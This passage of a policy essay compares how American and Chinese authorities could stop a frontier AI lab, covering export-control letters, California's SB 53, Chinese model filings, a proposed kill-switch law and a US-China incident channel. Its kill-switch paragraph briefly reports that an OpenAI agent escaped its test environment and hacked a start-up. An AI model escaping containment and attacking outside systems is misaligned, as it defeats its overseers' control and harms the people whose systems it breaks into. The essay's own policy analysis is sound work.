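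Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that three of the department's advisory opinions treat access to cloud software as outside export controls. Congress has been considering a bill to control such access, which would be unnecessary if the department already had that power. The letter also relied on a provision about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered all foreigners worldwide. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23.

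California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which no Chinese rule requires. The law protects employees who report catastrophic risks. California can fine a company that breaks these rules, but SB 53 gives it no power to halt a model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists a New York law that applies from 2027 and a bill that Illinois passed in May.

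The federal government wants to limit state AI laws such as SB 53. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a December 2025 order against state AI rules and a March 2026 proposal for Congress to set a single federal approach. The June order does not address the subject, as Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains binding unless Congress or a court overrides it.

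The Commerce Department's action in June 2026 makes it hard to argue that only Beijing can stop an AI laboratory. But that action applied to models already on sale, and a model the company has not released is a harder case.

### A dangerous result inside the laboratory

Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The company has not released the model, but its engineers already use it to help build the next one.

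In the United States, the June order would not require the company to tell anyone, because its framework is voluntary and its benchmark covers hacking, not biology. Anthropic has promised the government access to important models before a broad release, but a company could keep that promise and still use a model internally for months first. California officials would probably hear sooner, because SB 53 normally requires a large developer to send them a summary of its internal risks every three months. The developer must also report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, but a worrying test result would not necessarily count as an incident. An employee might go to the authorities before either deadline.

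If federal officials did find out, the Commerce Department could send another letter the same day. Its legal position would be stronger than it was with Fable 5, because staff who work on an unreleased model may have access to the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest case of controlled technology. But the letter would be much less effective, because it would stop only employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents from using the model.

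Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban locks out most of an American laboratory's engineers, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. That overstates the effect, because many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, but the ban might still exclude some of the people best able to fix the model. The government seems to have recognised this problem in June, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the controls on Mythos 5 after two weeks.

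A clear power to halt the work would probably need a new law. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reports that two members of Congress proposed one in July, after an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked a start-up. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a model. But TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) describes this as a power to act after a catastrophic incident, so it might not cover a frightening test result either.

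The American company could fight back openly by suing, talking to reporters and lobbying Congress. Anthropic published its objections on the evening it received the letter, and it was already in court over a Pentagon decision to label it a supply-chain risk. The government would have to consider whether it might lose a lawsuit. It would also worry about investors. Rozenshtein thinks a long ban on a frontier model could shake their confidence in the whole American AI industry.

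Chinese officials would probably know less at the start. The filing rules exempt internal use, so the company would not have to report anything to the CAC until it wanted to launch. Officials would not reliably learn the result through an ethics committee's review or TC260's voluntary reporting guidelines. A party member on the staff could tell them informally, as could a state-appointed director like the one at ByteDance, but a director chosen to supervise content might not see why a virology test mattered.

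Chinese law is also unclear about who could order the Chinese company to stop. Withholding a filing number would not end internal use, which would take a summons, an order under some broader law, or an instruction from the party leadership. In practice, managers would probably comply without asking which statute applied.

Once Chinese leaders had decided to act, they could probably move as fast as the Americans did. The CAC opened its review of Didi two days after the company's listing, and the Commerce Department acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. But Didi could not take new customers for about 18 months, while the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. The comparison is rough, because passenger data and a software bypass are different problems. Still, Didi had no realistic way to shorten its ban by suing or by arguing with the CAC in public.

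A Chinese developer would probably comply and then look for allies in its city government and in the ministries that want AI to grow. This worked on the 2023 rules, but those rules were still a draft when companies argued against them, and the top leadership had not issued an order.

Beijing would hesitate to stop one of the strongest Chinese AI companies, mainly because it wants them to catch up with American ones. Stopping one would look like a setback for the country, and the more officials had praised and funded the company, the more embarrassing the order would be.

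### Using the other country as a reason not to slow down

Both governments have warned about an AI race. At the World Economic Forum in January 2025, Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang spoke against unrestrained competition in AI and compared safety to the brakes a driver needs before accelerating. DeepSeek had released R1 the day before. Ding's comparison fits the party's usual view that security serves development, so it was not a promise to slow down.

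In September 2026 the Chinese and US governments held an AI dialogue as part of their trade consultations. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua in China Daily, called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive. When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the White House announced a channel for the two countries to contact each other about AI incidents. *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

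US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the US-China AI dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

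A government can only warn about what it knows. In the virus example, both governments might not learn of the result for months. The channel could be more useful once a government had stopped a company, because that government could explain why and ask the other to check its own models. Nothing announced so far would let either country verify that the other had checked.

American politicians and companies often cite China as a reason not to slow down. Trump's withdrawal of the May draft is the clearest example. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the leading American laboratories used this argument for years, and that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind made it together at the World Economic Forum. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed binding tests before release and giving the government power to block unsafe models.

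Graylin and Rosenwasser think the argument no longer holds, because China already reviews models before release and has told its companies not to buy some of the best chips available to them. Both claims are true, but they should not reassure an American laboratory much, because Chinese reviewers mainly check political content and Beijing limits chip imports to help Huawei. A Chinese rival could comply with both policies and still keep developing the kind of model that an American company had paused as too dangerous.

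Chinese officials refer more often to American restrictions than to American speed, as TC260 does when it lists export controls among AI's safety risks. The expectation that American companies will encounter new dangers first also gives Beijing a reason to wait before restraining anyone. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of fears about AI with Xi's insistence on human control, though Xi has yet to accept a delay to a Chinese model on those grounds.

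When a government restrains its own company, that company can also lose customers to the other country's firms. The day after Anthropic switched off its models, Zhipu released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as free of borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser present this as a response to the ban, but Zhipu must have finished training the model well before then, so only the sales pitch can have been a response. It was a good pitch, because any foreign business that had just lost Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2 and know that no government could switch it off.

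### Concentrated power and missing information

The best argument that Chinese firms are easier to restrain is that few people have to agree to do it. If the top leadership decides that a model must be stopped, a court is unlikely to suspend the order, and no opposition party will defend the company. A founder who objects in public risks much more than losing a contract. Officials can also keep a ban in place for a long time, as they did with Didi, and Beijing has already accepted slower AI progress to promote domestic chips. It might also accept slower progress for safety if its leaders were frightened enough.

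American restraint looks fragile by comparison. It depends on a contested reading of export law and on a president who delayed even a voluntary scheme for fear of China. The one company it seriously affected was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon, so it is unclear whether officials would treat a favoured company the same way. American officials are in an even weaker position on open-weight models. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, finds that Supreme Court rulings have left the federal government little room to regulate them. Under the draft export rules in Announcement No. 48, China's ministries could simply stop issuing automatic licences.

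However, the companies the Chinese state would have to restrain are the ones it is counting on for growth and national independence. Although its leaders can stop any company, they have little reason to look for grounds to stop these. They may also never hear about the danger, since managers and local officials would both suffer for reporting it.

Independent critics reduce this problem in the United States. Researchers at another company found the flaw in Fable 5. Bloomberg published the government's secret letter four days after it was sent, and lawyers soon disputed it in detail. Such critics can expose dangers that officials have missed and show when officials have overreacted. Chinese scholars and companies criticise draft rules and sometimes get them changed, but few would openly challenge an order against a particular company.

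But the American advantage is smaller than it looks. The White House is withholding its framework from the people best placed to find faults in it. Tucker (2026) reports in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that lawmakers have attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc". In any country, a developer that expects political punishment has a reason to keep bad test results to itself.

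Chinese firms are probably easier to restrain than American ones once a model is on the market, and the restraint probably lasts longer. They are probably no easier to restrain while a model is still in the laboratory, because the Chinese government can't act on a danger until someone reports it. American officials might learn of such a danger sooner, but only because one U.S. state requires regular reports and protects employees who speak up.
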